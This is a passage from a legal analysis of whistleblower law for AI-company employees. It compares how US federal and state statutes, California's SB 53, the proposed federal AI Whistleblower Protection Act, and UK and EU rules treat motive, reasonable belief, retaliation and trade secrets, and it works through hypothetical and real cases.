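The Federal Circuit then found other exclusions that Congress had not written, such as those for reports made to the wrongdoer, reports made as part of an employee's normal duties, and reports of facts already known. Congress therefore stopped relying on the word "any" and, in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, listed the reasons courts may not use to deny protection. Under the current text, a disclosure "shall not be excluded" from protection because of "the employee's or applicant's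 motive for making the disclosure". The same list deals with the other exclusions, and with disclosures that were not in writing or were made off duty.

The 2012 Act keeps the requirement of reasonable belief and defines it. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew, or could readily have found out, could reasonably conclude that they showed wrongdoing. The employee need not be disinterested. For example, a government scientist who despises an AI company may report that it submitted doctored test results, and a court will judge whether her belief was reasonable by the files she had seen.

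An agency can still defend itself by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Courts then consider how strong the agency's reasons were, how it treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle, and whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, but the whistleblower's own motive is not one of these factors.

The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees, has argued that a disclosure stays protected whatever the employee's motive. According to Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblowers with axes to grind are protected*, the office made this argument in a case before the board that hears those employees' appeals, and said the board had "long acknowledged" the point.

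These protections cover federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. They apply to a researcher who tests models at a government institute, but not to an engineer at the company that built the model.

### Michigan, Minnesota and California

*Fiorillo* continued to influence Michigan law after it had stopped applying to the law it interpreted. The state's Whistleblowers' Protection Act covers an employee who "reports or is about to report" a violation or suspected violation of law to a public body, "unless the employee knows that the report is false". In 1997 the Michigan Supreme Court repeated the phrase about personal vindictiveness, taking it from a federal trial court's opinion.

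That phrase became an issue in the case of Bruce Whitman, the police chief of the city of Burton. He had insisted that the city pay him for unused leave, as a local ordinance required, while it was trying to save money. The mayor later declined to reappoint him. A jury decided in his favour, but the Michigan Court of Appeals overturned the verdict because he had acted for his own benefit and not to inform the public. In *Whitman v. City of Burton* (2013) the state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the Act's wording does not address an employee's motivation, and that judges should not add such a condition. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the remaining issues, including whether the complaint had caused the mayor's decision.

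Mr Whitman's complaint resembled the holiday-pay dispute that the British government gave as an example of a private matter. But Michigan has no public-interest test, so once the court removed the motive test, a dispute about the chief's own money could qualify like any other report of a breach of law.

Minnesota's courts had interpreted "in good faith, reports" to require that an employee report for the purpose of exposing an illegality. In 2013 the legislature amended the state's Whistleblower Act to define good faith by reference to another part of it, which withholds protection from statements that the employee knows to be false or makes in reckless disregard of the truth. James Friedlander later sued his former employer, the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences, in federal court, and the judge asked the Minnesota Supreme Court whether the new definition had abolished the purpose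 requirement. In *Friedlander v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2017), the court held that it had.

Minnesota's good-faith test now requires employees to be honest and not reckless about the truth, which is less demanding than requiring a reasonable belief. The analyst who believed the joke about the logs was careless, but she could argue that she was not reckless, since she had no particular reason to doubt her colleague. If he had told her ten minutes later that he was joking and she had sent the report anyway, that argument would be hopeless.

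The California case, *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), concerned a college dean who said her employer had punished her for reporting suspected breaches of law. One of the statutes she relied on protects a "good faith communication" by a community college employee about improper government activity or a danger to health or safety. The trial judge let the jury consider her personal motives when deciding whether her disclosures were protected. The Court of Appeal held that this was an error. Protection depended on whether she honestly and reasonably believed what she reported, and a person can hold such a belief even if she also has a private reason for reporting.

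The same court accepted that a disclosure is not protected if it is a debatable difference of opinion about policy, a limit that could matter more to AI employees than motive does. An employee who writes that her company should wait six months before releasing a model may be expressing such an opinion. She has a stronger claim to protection if she writes that the company skipped a test it was legally required to run.

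### The two belief standards in California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets two standards of belief in neighbouring clauses. The clause against retaliation protects a covered employee who "has reasonable cause to believe" that the information they report shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's rules on such models. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

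Another clause requires large developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports. A covered employee may use it if she "believes in good faith" that the information shows the same kind of danger or breach. "In good faith" modifies "believes", and *Mize-Kurzman* supports reading it to mean honestly. An employee who detests the chief executive may therefore use the process, provided she believes what she writes.

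The lower standard makes sense for an anonymous channel, because a company that wants early warnings should not ask people to prove their case before they report. But employees are at risk if anonymity fails. Suppose a safety tester misreads a chart and reports through the channel that the company has concealed a dangerous result. The company has to receive the report and send her monthly updates on its response. If it then works out who she is and dismisses her, she has to rely on the retaliation clause, which protects an honest mistake only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who reads only the company's instructions for the channel could easily overestimate her protection.

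Neither clause depends on motive, but both are narrow in other ways. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The Act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find the concealed result may not be covered.

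The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues say means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They regard the federal bill's standard as considerably broader. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* adds that SB 53, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.

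The engineer in the other team may instead be able to use California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute. SB 53 is a state statute, so she can rely on section 1102.5 if the concealment broke it, but not if the company is doing something dangerous that no rule forbids.

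### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its own law on advanced AI developers, in 2025 without whistleblower protection. An AI employee there would look to section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which Sayidali and colleagues treat as an exception among state laws because it is not limited to breaches of law. It covers an activity that the employee "reasonably believes" is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

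Section 740 does use the phrase "good faith", but for how an employee notifies her employer. Before going to a public body, she must usually have made a "good faith effort" to notify the employer, meaning a genuine attempt to tell a supervisor. Her motive for reporting doesn't affect whether she has met this requirement. Telling her supervisor plainly is enough even if she does it out of spite, whereas good motives don't make up for emailing an address that she knows nobody reads.

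By contrast, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has, since January 2025, protected disclosures by employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Act previously required "reasonable cause to believe". On the ordinary meaning of the new words, the analyst who misunderstood the joke would qualify for protection in Illinois but not in New York.

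### The wording of the federal AI bill

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that under the bill before Congress whistleblowers need not prove that anyone broke the law, "only that they act in good faith". Legal 500 instead describes the bill's test as one of reasonable belief, as do Sayidali and colleagues.

The text supports the second description. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025) would bar employers from punishing a worker for "any lawful act" of reporting an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation, or conduct that the worker "reasonably believes constitutes" one. The companion House bill, H.R.3460, has the same words about belief. The Senate bill does not contain the phrase "good faith". Luskin's phrase is fair shorthand for the honesty that any reasonable belief requires, but it could mislead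 a worker into thinking that sincerity alone is enough, or that a grudge would disqualify her.

"Bad faith" appears once in the bill, in a rule about procedure. A worker must first complain to the Department of Labor. If it has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can go to a federal court, unless the delay is due to her bad faith. The bill also borrows the Department of Labor procedure from a statute on aviation workers, under which the department can order a worker to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees if her complaint is frivolous or brought in bad faith. Both provisions concern how she conducts the claim, not her reasons for making the original disclosure.

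The sentence about belief has two halves, joined by "or". The first covers information about a real vulnerability or violation and does not mention belief. The second protects a person who reasonably believes that there is a vulnerability or violation, even if there is none. As worded, the first half would protect an employee who made a wild guess out of spite and turned out to be right. This is generous but hardly reckless, since the public gains a true report and the first half does not protect a person who guesses wrong.

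Under S.1792, what the employee must believe depends on which term she relies on. The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The British security engineer who worried that a foreign intelligence service could copy her company's model had to show that a crime was more likely than not. Under the bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the weak security could allow the copying.

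An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who relies on the second definition must therefore reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the company has failed to respond appropriately. If she reports that a model can help design a pathogen but knows that the company has withdrawn it and told the authorities, she has not reported a failure to respond.

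Employers could use the word "lawful" against a whistleblower. A company might concede that its engineer reasonably believed what she reported but argue that she broke the law by copying the files. The separate federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may help her in that dispute. Her feelings about her manager are irrelevant to the company's argument, which is about how she obtained and shared the information.

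S.1792 has no equivalent of the 2012 clause on motive. A court could therefore add a motive test, as the court in *Fiorillo* did with a statute that also required a reasonable belief and did not mention motive. A company could argue that Congress excluded motive for federal employees and chose not to do so here. An employee would reply that Congress has twice rejected *Fiorillo*, and that a court should apply the conditions in the text, as the Michigan court did in *Whitman*. The employee has the better argument, but might have to pay legal fees to make it.

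The bill does not let a court reduce compensation because of motive either. A successful claimant's relief "shall include" reinstatement and twice the back pay owed, with interest. An engineer who earns $300,000 and is out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in back pay, plus interest, whatever her motive. In the UK or Ireland, a tribunal could reduce her award by up to a quarter because of her motive.

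In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" protections in amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues list the reasonable-belief standard among the amendment's strengths. They also credit it with extending protection to contractors, but S.1792 as introduced already covers independent contractors, including former ones.

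### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he does not control when the bill advances. In June 2025 his office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the health committee's chairman to support the bill.

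In late September 2026 he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

Reports from the same weeks about other AI bills are easy to mistake for news of the whistleblower bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to a bill by John Kennedy that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, covers a bill by Senator Mark Warner. Paul's objection was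 that an open-ended mandate could burden AI products throughout the economy, which does not easily apply to a law that bars employers from punishing whistleblowers.

The defence bill is the more promising route, because Congress passes one every year and seldom lets a single amendment stop it. For the same reason, negotiators can drop the amendment without much notice. Supporters still want changes to the text, and AIWI has set out five categories of them. If neither version becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

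## Assessing AI employees who report from grievance or conviction

The easiest way to compare the British, European and American rules is to apply each to the same report, first from an employee with a grudge and then from one acting from conviction.

### Hypothetical: the unfinished tests

An AI company employs evaluators to test new models for dangerous abilities. It plans six tests for its next model but releases it when only four are finished. One of the unfinished tests uses 100 questions about altering viruses to assess whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous one. Under the company's internal rules, a model that gets 60 or more right needs extra safeguards. On release day the evaluators have marked 40 answers and found 31 correct, so the model needs only 29 of the remaining 60 to reach the threshold. The company's published safety policy promises "appropriate testing"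 before release without saying which tests, and no law clearly forbids the release.

An evaluator reports these facts accurately to a regulator. The company finds out and dismisses the evaluator because of the report.

In both versions, the evaluator believes what they report. In one, the evaluator is Ruth, who reports mainly because she is furious with her manager for refusing her a promotion the week before. In the other, it is Owen, who has no complaint about his job but wants every company to stop developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) and hopes his report will help bring that about.

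If the regulator is one to which the law lets employees report, the likely results are these:

| Law | Ruth (refused promotion) | Owen (wants a halt) | Element that decides the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK before 2013 | Probably loses | Probably wins, narrowly | Good faith, including freedom from a predominant ulterior motive |
| UK now | Probably wins, perhaps with a reduced award | Probably wins | Reasonable belief that people are in danger or that someone has broken a legal duty |
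| EU Directive | Probably wins | Probably wins | Reasonable grounds to believe that the release breached the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Probably wins | Probably wins | Reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Could go either way | Could go either way | Whether the company responded appropriately to the danger |

### Where motive changes the result

Under the *Street* rule, Ruth would have lost her protection if a tribunal found that anger was her predominant motive, however accurate her figures were. The company would have pointed to the dates, and her lawyer would have disputed that they showed anger was her main motive. Ruth might have worried about the test for weeks but kept quiet because she wanted the promotion. Once her manager refused it, she had less to lose by reporting. The timing is consistent with both explanations, so a tribunal that followed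 *Lucas* and required cogent evidence of bad faith should have looked for more than the dates.

Owen's case would have been harder to predict. He wants the regulator to make the company withdraw the model, which would remedy the wrong, but he also sees withdrawal as a step towards stopping the whole industry. The company's lawyer would call the campaign an ulterior motive. Owen's lawyer could compare him to a road-safety campaigner who reports a lorry with bad brakes because he wants both safer roads and those brakes repaired. This is the better argument, unless the evidence shows that Owen didn't want the particular danger removed. A message in which he hoped for a disaster that would turn the public against AI would badly damage his case.

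Under current UK law, after *Chesterton*, the evaluators need only have reasonably believed that the disclosure served the public interest. Owen can show this easily because the public interest is his main concern. Ruth has to persuade the tribunal that she was also thinking of the people the model might harm, which is plausible because her job is to measure that harm. The tribunal could still reduce her award for bad faith, but it would have little reason to reduce Owen's.

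The other three laws have no condition about motive. They differ over what the evaluators must have reported.

### Where the subject matter decides

In London, the company would argue that a test score does not endanger anyone. UK law requires a future danger to be more likely than not, and few experts would say that of an attack with a man-made virus. The evaluators would do better to argue that the public is already in danger, as it would be if a company sold a drug before finishing the safety trials. It is uncertain whether a tribunal would accept the comparison.

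An evaluator in London could also rely on a breach of a legal obligation. UK whistleblowing law covers breaches of foreign law, so if the company offers the model in the EU, the evaluator can argue that their disclosure tends to show a breach of the EU's AI Act.

The same argument would be central to a claim under the EU Directive. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and address large-scale risks, but does not require them to finish every planned test before release. The company could argue that four tests were enough. The evaluators don't have to win that argument, because Article 6 requires only reasonable grounds. An evaluator who knows that the company skipped the rest of a test on biological weapons probably has such grounds.

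In California, SB 53 gives the evaluators two possible grounds for a claim. The first is that the model could help amateurs make viruses, which could contribute to more than 50 deaths. Its 31 correct answers out of 40 are some evidence of this, though the company would reply that answering questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. The second is that the company broke its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. But a promise of "appropriate testing" is so vague that the company could hardly break it. Ruth and Owen would have had a much simpler claim if the company had promised to finish all six tests.

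Khalid (2026) reports in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that internet freedom advocates think SB 53 is now too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively. That view is too pessimistic for these two employees, because their job makes them covered employees under the law.

The federal bill is the least predictable of the five because it includes the condition that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Suppose that on release day the company switched on a filter that blocks most questions about viruses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic", and argue that the employee has no protection. They want Congress to delete the condition, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. Ruth and Owen could reply that they reasonably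 thought the filter inadequate, and as evaluators they may know how easily users get round it. But they would have to defend their opinion of the company's response as well as of the model.

Gitau and colleagues identify two more gaps in the bill. It covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so it would not protect an evaluator whose only complaint was that the company had broken SB 53. It also covers a company's own employees and contractors but probably not the staff of an independent organisation that tests the model under an agreement with the company. If Ruth worked for such an organisation, she might know just as much about the unfinished test and still have no claim against the developer.

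A regulator may welcome a report even if the law does not protect the person who made it. According to Mondaq, New York's attorney general has invited people who know of "unsafe or illegal conduct" at AI companies to complain through a confidential portal. An evaluator who uses it must still meet the conditions of a whistleblower statute to be protected if her employer dismisses her.

If the evaluators had not marked any answers by release day, Ruth and Owen would know that the test was unfinished but have no idea how the model was doing. Their argument about present danger would be much weaker in Britain. In California they would have little reason to believe in a catastrophic danger, and under the federal bill their fear would probably be too speculative. They might still win under the Directive, because failing to evaluate a model can itself breach the AI Act. The London evaluators could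 make the same argument if the company operates in the EU.

Ruth's anger and Owen's convictions have not changed, and the missing marks would hurt their claims just as much if both had acted purely from concern for the public.

### Whether conviction undermines reasonable belief

An employer might say that Owen's belief cannot be reasonable because his convictions would have led him to believe in the danger whatever the test showed. Someone who thinks all frontier AI threatens humanity may read every ambiguous result as confirmation.

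This argument is wrong about most of what Owen reported. The company released the model, two tests were unfinished, and 31 of the 40 marked answers were correct. Anyone with access to the test log would believe these things, so it doesn't matter that Owen was pleased to find them.

The employer has a stronger case when it disputes Owen's inference from the score to the danger, because people with different starting opinions can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same score. Suppose a score this high is five times as likely from a model that can help amateurs as from one that cannot. A colleague who initially saw a 5% chance that the model could help should raise that estimate to about 21%, while Owen, who started at 50%, should raise his to about 83%. If the legal test is whether harm is more likely than not, Owen's starting opinion could determine the result.

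But the dispute is then about the grounds for that opinion. Owen might have based it on published experiments, the scores of earlier models and conversations with biologists. If an informed person could have started at 50% for those reasons, his conclusion is reasonable, even though his colleague's different conclusion is too. He has no adequate grounds if he picked the figure because he thinks AI companies are wicked.

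An employer can therefore attack Owen's grounds directly. It might show that the previous model also got 31 of the first 40 questions right, that a later laboratory trial found it gave amateurs no useful help, and that Owen had read the results. He would then need to explain why the new model was different. The employer could also show that the questions came from a textbook anyone can buy. Evidence that Owen had attended a protest outside the company's offices would not weaken his grounds.

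An employee's past warnings are relevant only if they help show whether his method is sound. If he called each of the last five models dangerous because he misread the same chart in the same way, a tribunal could doubt his reading of it for the sixth. Five warnings that rested on different evidence, or that led the company to add safeguards, would give the tribunal much less reason to think he was careless this time.

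The disinterested observer test in the US federal employees' statute is a convenient check even where the statute does not apply. It depends on what such an observer could conclude from the facts available to Owen, so his conviction counts neither for nor against him. The employer cannot use that conviction to discredit good evidence, and strong feelings cannot make up for evidence Owen lacks.

Owen may sincerely think that any report which slows AI development benefits everyone, but he must still have grounds for the facts he reports. If he told the regulator that the evaluators had marked the whole test when he knew they had marked only 40 answers, he would be knowingly reporting a falsehood, even if he thought it served a good cause.

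### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Public arguments about the motives of real AI employees have focused on money and ideology. They have mostly been about people who resigned, so they come from journalists and commentators rather than from courts that had heard evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI was then pressing departing employees to sign contracts that would have stopped them from criticising it, even using public facts. Bullock and Arnold recount that those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

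His defenders took this as proof of sincerity, and it is good evidence that he was not speaking for money. OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but this does not weaken the evidence about his motive, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

The refusal does not show that his judgement of OpenAI was correct, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. It also would not have helped him much under a whistleblower statute. Most of these laws require information about a breach or a fairly definite danger, and a loss of confidence in a company's future conduct is an opinion.

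### Jacob Coxon and the argument over his motives

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about four months. In posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The next day he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a way of advertising it. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* concluded more broadly that people find a warning harder to dismiss when someone gives up money to make it. Mills contrasted him with researchers who left Google over safety after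 years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

But Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor later asked whether this damaged his credibility, he agreed that the equity was "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The answer makes it hard to present him as indifferent to wealth, but it is weaker evidence against his sincerity, because he had attacked OpenAI too and proposed restraints that would probably reduce the value of his shares.

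Other critics focused on ideology. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleges that Coxon belonged to an organised movement of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that he timed his resignation with its support, but grants that his fears seem heartfelt. If the allegation is true, Coxon's work did not create his fears, although it could still have given him evidence for them. It is also rather hard to argue both that he had long held these fears and that he did not mean what he said.

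The dispute about outside help concerns his honesty more directly. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm with clients in the AI-safety movement had been working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) describes the evidence as accounts from two people with direct knowledge and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him an interview. He answered "Not at all" that same day when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing.

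Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it. An email written the day after the post does not contradict this. But if the firm was already acting for him when he spoke on Fox, the email is hard to reconcile with his answer there, which was not limited to the period before the post. RedState, a partisan conservative site, treats the point as settled. Coxon and the firm did not respond to Pirate Wires, and no one has checked the two sources' accounts.

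A journalist defended Coxon in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. This is a fair reply to the claim that the public reaction was manufactured, but a popular post can still have had professional help.

Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR* notes that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge Coxon's claims about risk. If a court found that he had lied about the firm, it could reasonably trust him less on matters that depended on his word, such as what colleagues told him in private. He has some corroboration on that subject. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,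 replied publicly that staff there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. An employer would therefore struggle to argue that such a fear is unreasonable just because it is extreme.

Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon said the same to CNN. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. These careful statements would have been a serious problem if he had needed whistleblower protection. He described little present wrongdoing, and he spoke to the public, whereas SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to particular authorities and people inside the company. A court could have rejected a claim on those grounds without considering his equity, his friends or his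 publicist.

### What an employer should do after *Kong*

An employer that receives a report from someone like Ruth or Owen may have a legitimate complaint about that person's behaviour. In the UK, the leading guidance on such complaints is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022).

Ling Kong was the bank's head of financial audit. In October 2018 she told its head of legal, Jenny Harding, that a standard agreement designed for lending between banks gave too little protection when the bank used it in deals with other kinds of company. She also questioned Ms Harding's legal awareness, both in that conversation and in an email the next day. Ms Harding was upset, complained to colleagues, refused mediation and said she could no longer work with Ms Kong. The bank dismissed Ms Kong six weeks after the conversation.

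The employment tribunal found Ms Kong's dismissal "wholly unfair" in the ordinary sense, but it rejected her claim that she was dismissed for whistleblowing. The managers who dismissed her had objected mainly to her personal criticism of Ms Harding, not to her warning about the agreement. Ms Harding's own hostile treatment of Ms Kong was partly a response to the warning, and a claim about that treatment would have succeeded if Ms Kong had brought it in time.

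The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Lady Justice Simler held that a tribunal may distinguish a disclosure from conduct connected with it if the conduct is genuinely separate and is the real reason for the employer's action. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, had asked the court to say that conduct would normally be separable only if it was wholly unreasonable or amounted to serious misconduct. The court refused to set a threshold. The reason in the decision-makers' minds is what matters, even if the tribunal thinks they judged the conduct too harshly.

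DAC Beachcroft reports Protect's concern that the judgment will weaken whistleblowers' protection. The concern is understandable, since the tribunal had described Ms Kong's email as conciliatory, yet she still lost the whistleblowing claim because of its wording. Simler limited the argument by saying that employers will rarely be able to rely on the upset a disclosure causes or on criticism inherent in it, and that tribunals must look especially closely at the employer's explanation when the whistleblower has behaved no worse than people ordinarily do. The bank still lost the ordinary unfair dismissal claim, and the tribunal declined to reduce Ms Kong's compensation for her part in the quarrel.

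An employer should start with the content of the report. In the hypothetical, someone who had no part in the release should get the test log, check the 31 correct answers and decide whether the model needs more safeguards. That person doesn't need to know about Ruth's promotion to do this. Managers who begin by discussing her resentment lose time if the model is dangerous, and they create evidence that the report was on their minds when they later decided what to do about her.

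Ruth's complaint about the promotion should go into a separate file, and a different person should decide it. The company should find out whether she was treated unfairly. Accurate dates protect both sides, because the refusal came before her report and so cannot have been retaliation for it, but a second refusal six months later might be. Owen has no grievance to record. His opinion that frontier AI should stop is not misconduct, and an employer that punishes him for it could face a separate claim in Britain, where equality law protects some philosophical beliefs. An appeal tribunal held in 2009 that a belief about climate change could qualify.

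The employer should consider discipline only then, and it should write down exactly which conduct it objects to. If Ruth tells the regulator that her manager approved the release carelessly, the criticism is part of the disclosure. Owen's irritating habit of raising the test at every meeting is usually part of the disclosure too, because Simler recognised that whistleblowers often have to repeat themselves. It would be different if Ruth threatened her manager with violence, or if Owen published the virus questions with the model's best answers. The regulator would not need either act to understand the report, and the company could object just as strongly if there had been no report.

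Harsh wording is the difficult case. After *Kong*, a British employer might defend dismissing Ruth for adding that her manager was ignorant of basic biology, if that remark was truly the main reason, but relying on this defence would be unwise. UK law applies a looser test of the employer's reason to penalties short of dismissal, so a written warning for the same remark could be harder to defend than a dismissal. The federal bill would make dismissals harder to defend than they are in the UK because, according to Gitau and colleagues, the employee would have to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor.

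The manager Ruth criticised should not decide her punishment, and the person who does should check the manager's account instead of simply accepting it. If a senior manager invents a reason for dismissal to hide his objection to a disclosure, a British tribunal can treat his hidden reason as the employer's. The decision-maker should also find out what happened to other employees who behaved the same way. The tribunal in Ms Kong's case noticed that a colleague had shouted at her and kept his job.

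## Assessing disclosures that may benefit a competitor or the whistleblower

Ruth wanted to get back at her manager and Owen wanted to stop the industry, but neither could make money from what they told the regulator. An employee who is about to join a competitor might profit from a disclosure. A report about AI safety often contains company secrets, such as how a company tests a model and what the model scored, and these could save a rival months of work.

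An employee's grudge hardly affects the harm her report does to the company, because the regulator receives the same figures either way. A wish to help a competitor is more worrying because it can change what she does with the information. She may copy far more than her report needs, or send a second set to her new employer. Several laws that generally ignore motive therefore still impose a purpose condition on disclosures that contain trade secrets or go outside official channels.

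An advantage to competitors doesn't by itself make a report suspect, though. Any true report about a dangerous product harms its maker and helps the companies that sell alternatives. In competition law, helping competitors is part of the aim. The recitals in the European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* (2019) justify protecting people who report breaches of competition law partly because doing so gives businesses a level playing field.

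### The American immunity and the word "solely"

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US company can sue a former employee in federal court for taking its trade secrets. The same Act includes an immunity for whistleblowers, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. An employee is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret "in confidence" to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

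Congress did not use the word "solely" in the two neighbouring provisions. One lets a person include a trade secret in a court document filed under seal, so that the public can't read it. The other lets an employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only as the court orders.

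A court could read "solely" to cover everything the employee hoped to achieve. She would then lose the immunity if she also hoped, for example, to please a new employer. That would be stricter than *Street*, which considered only the predominant motive. Alternatively, a court could apply "solely" to the use she intends for the secret. She would then keep the immunity if she gave the information to an official only so that the official could look into the violation, even if she was glad that an investigation would delay her old employer's product. This reading fits the rest of the provision better, because a secret she shares in confidence with an official doesn't reach the rival.

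The first reported decision on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), lends this reading some support. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurer Unum. On 21 September 2016, a Unum lawyer interviewed him for an internal investigation into the company's claims practices. Over the next eight days he left the office with two boxes, a briefcase, two shopping bags and his company laptop. He gave documents to his attorney, who copied them, and Unum couldn't get them back. When Unum sued, Loftus asked the court to dismiss the case because of the immunity.

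Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the case. At that stage he had to assume that Unum's allegations were true, and they did not establish which documents Mr Loftus had taken, whether his attorney had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything besides investigating a violation. Mr Loftus had not filed a whistleblower lawsuit, and the judge could not tell what violation he suspected. The case could continue without any suggestion that he was working for a rival, because it was uncertain what he wanted the documents for.

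CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) objects that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the expense and strain of defending such a lawsuit at all. The criticism is fair, since an employee who wins after two years of litigation may already have spent her savings. But the statute is partly at fault, because a judge can seldom determine a person's sole purpose from the employer's complaint.

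In 2018 the employee in *Christian* successfully invoked the immunity, which Mr Loftus had failed to do. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) concludes that employees can invoke the immunity more easily after they have sued, and a lawsuit does help show why they want the documents. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* cautions that the two courts did not necessarily disagree about the law. Mr Loftus might have won if he had first filed an answer to the complaint, because the judge could then have considered his side as well as Unum's.

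Other limits on the immunity matter as much as "solely". It protects only against liability under trade-secret law. Judge Hillman ordered Mr Loftus to hand over the documents because Unum was likely to win a separate claim for conversion (wrongly taking or keeping someone else's property). Under the US Code, the immunity also does not excuse acts that the law otherwise prohibits, such as accessing files without authorisation. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has no "suspected violation" to report.

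### Trade secrets in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a company's claim against a person who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if the person acted "for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". An employee who acted only to help a competitor would fail this condition, but one who also wanted to protect the public interest could argue that she met it, because the article does not include the word "solely".

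Three years later, Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive made this condition unnecessary in many cases. If a report contains trade secrets and the person who made it meets that directive's conditions, the law treats the disclosure as lawful. She then doesn't need the exception in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, and the court does not examine whether she wanted to protect the public.

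The Whistleblower Directive's limit on disclosing more than necessary prevents much of the harm a company might expect from a report. An evaluator who reports an unfinished safety test may need to include the score, but she has no reason to include the code used to train the model. The authority that receives the report must not use or disclose any trade secrets in it beyond what it needs to follow up.

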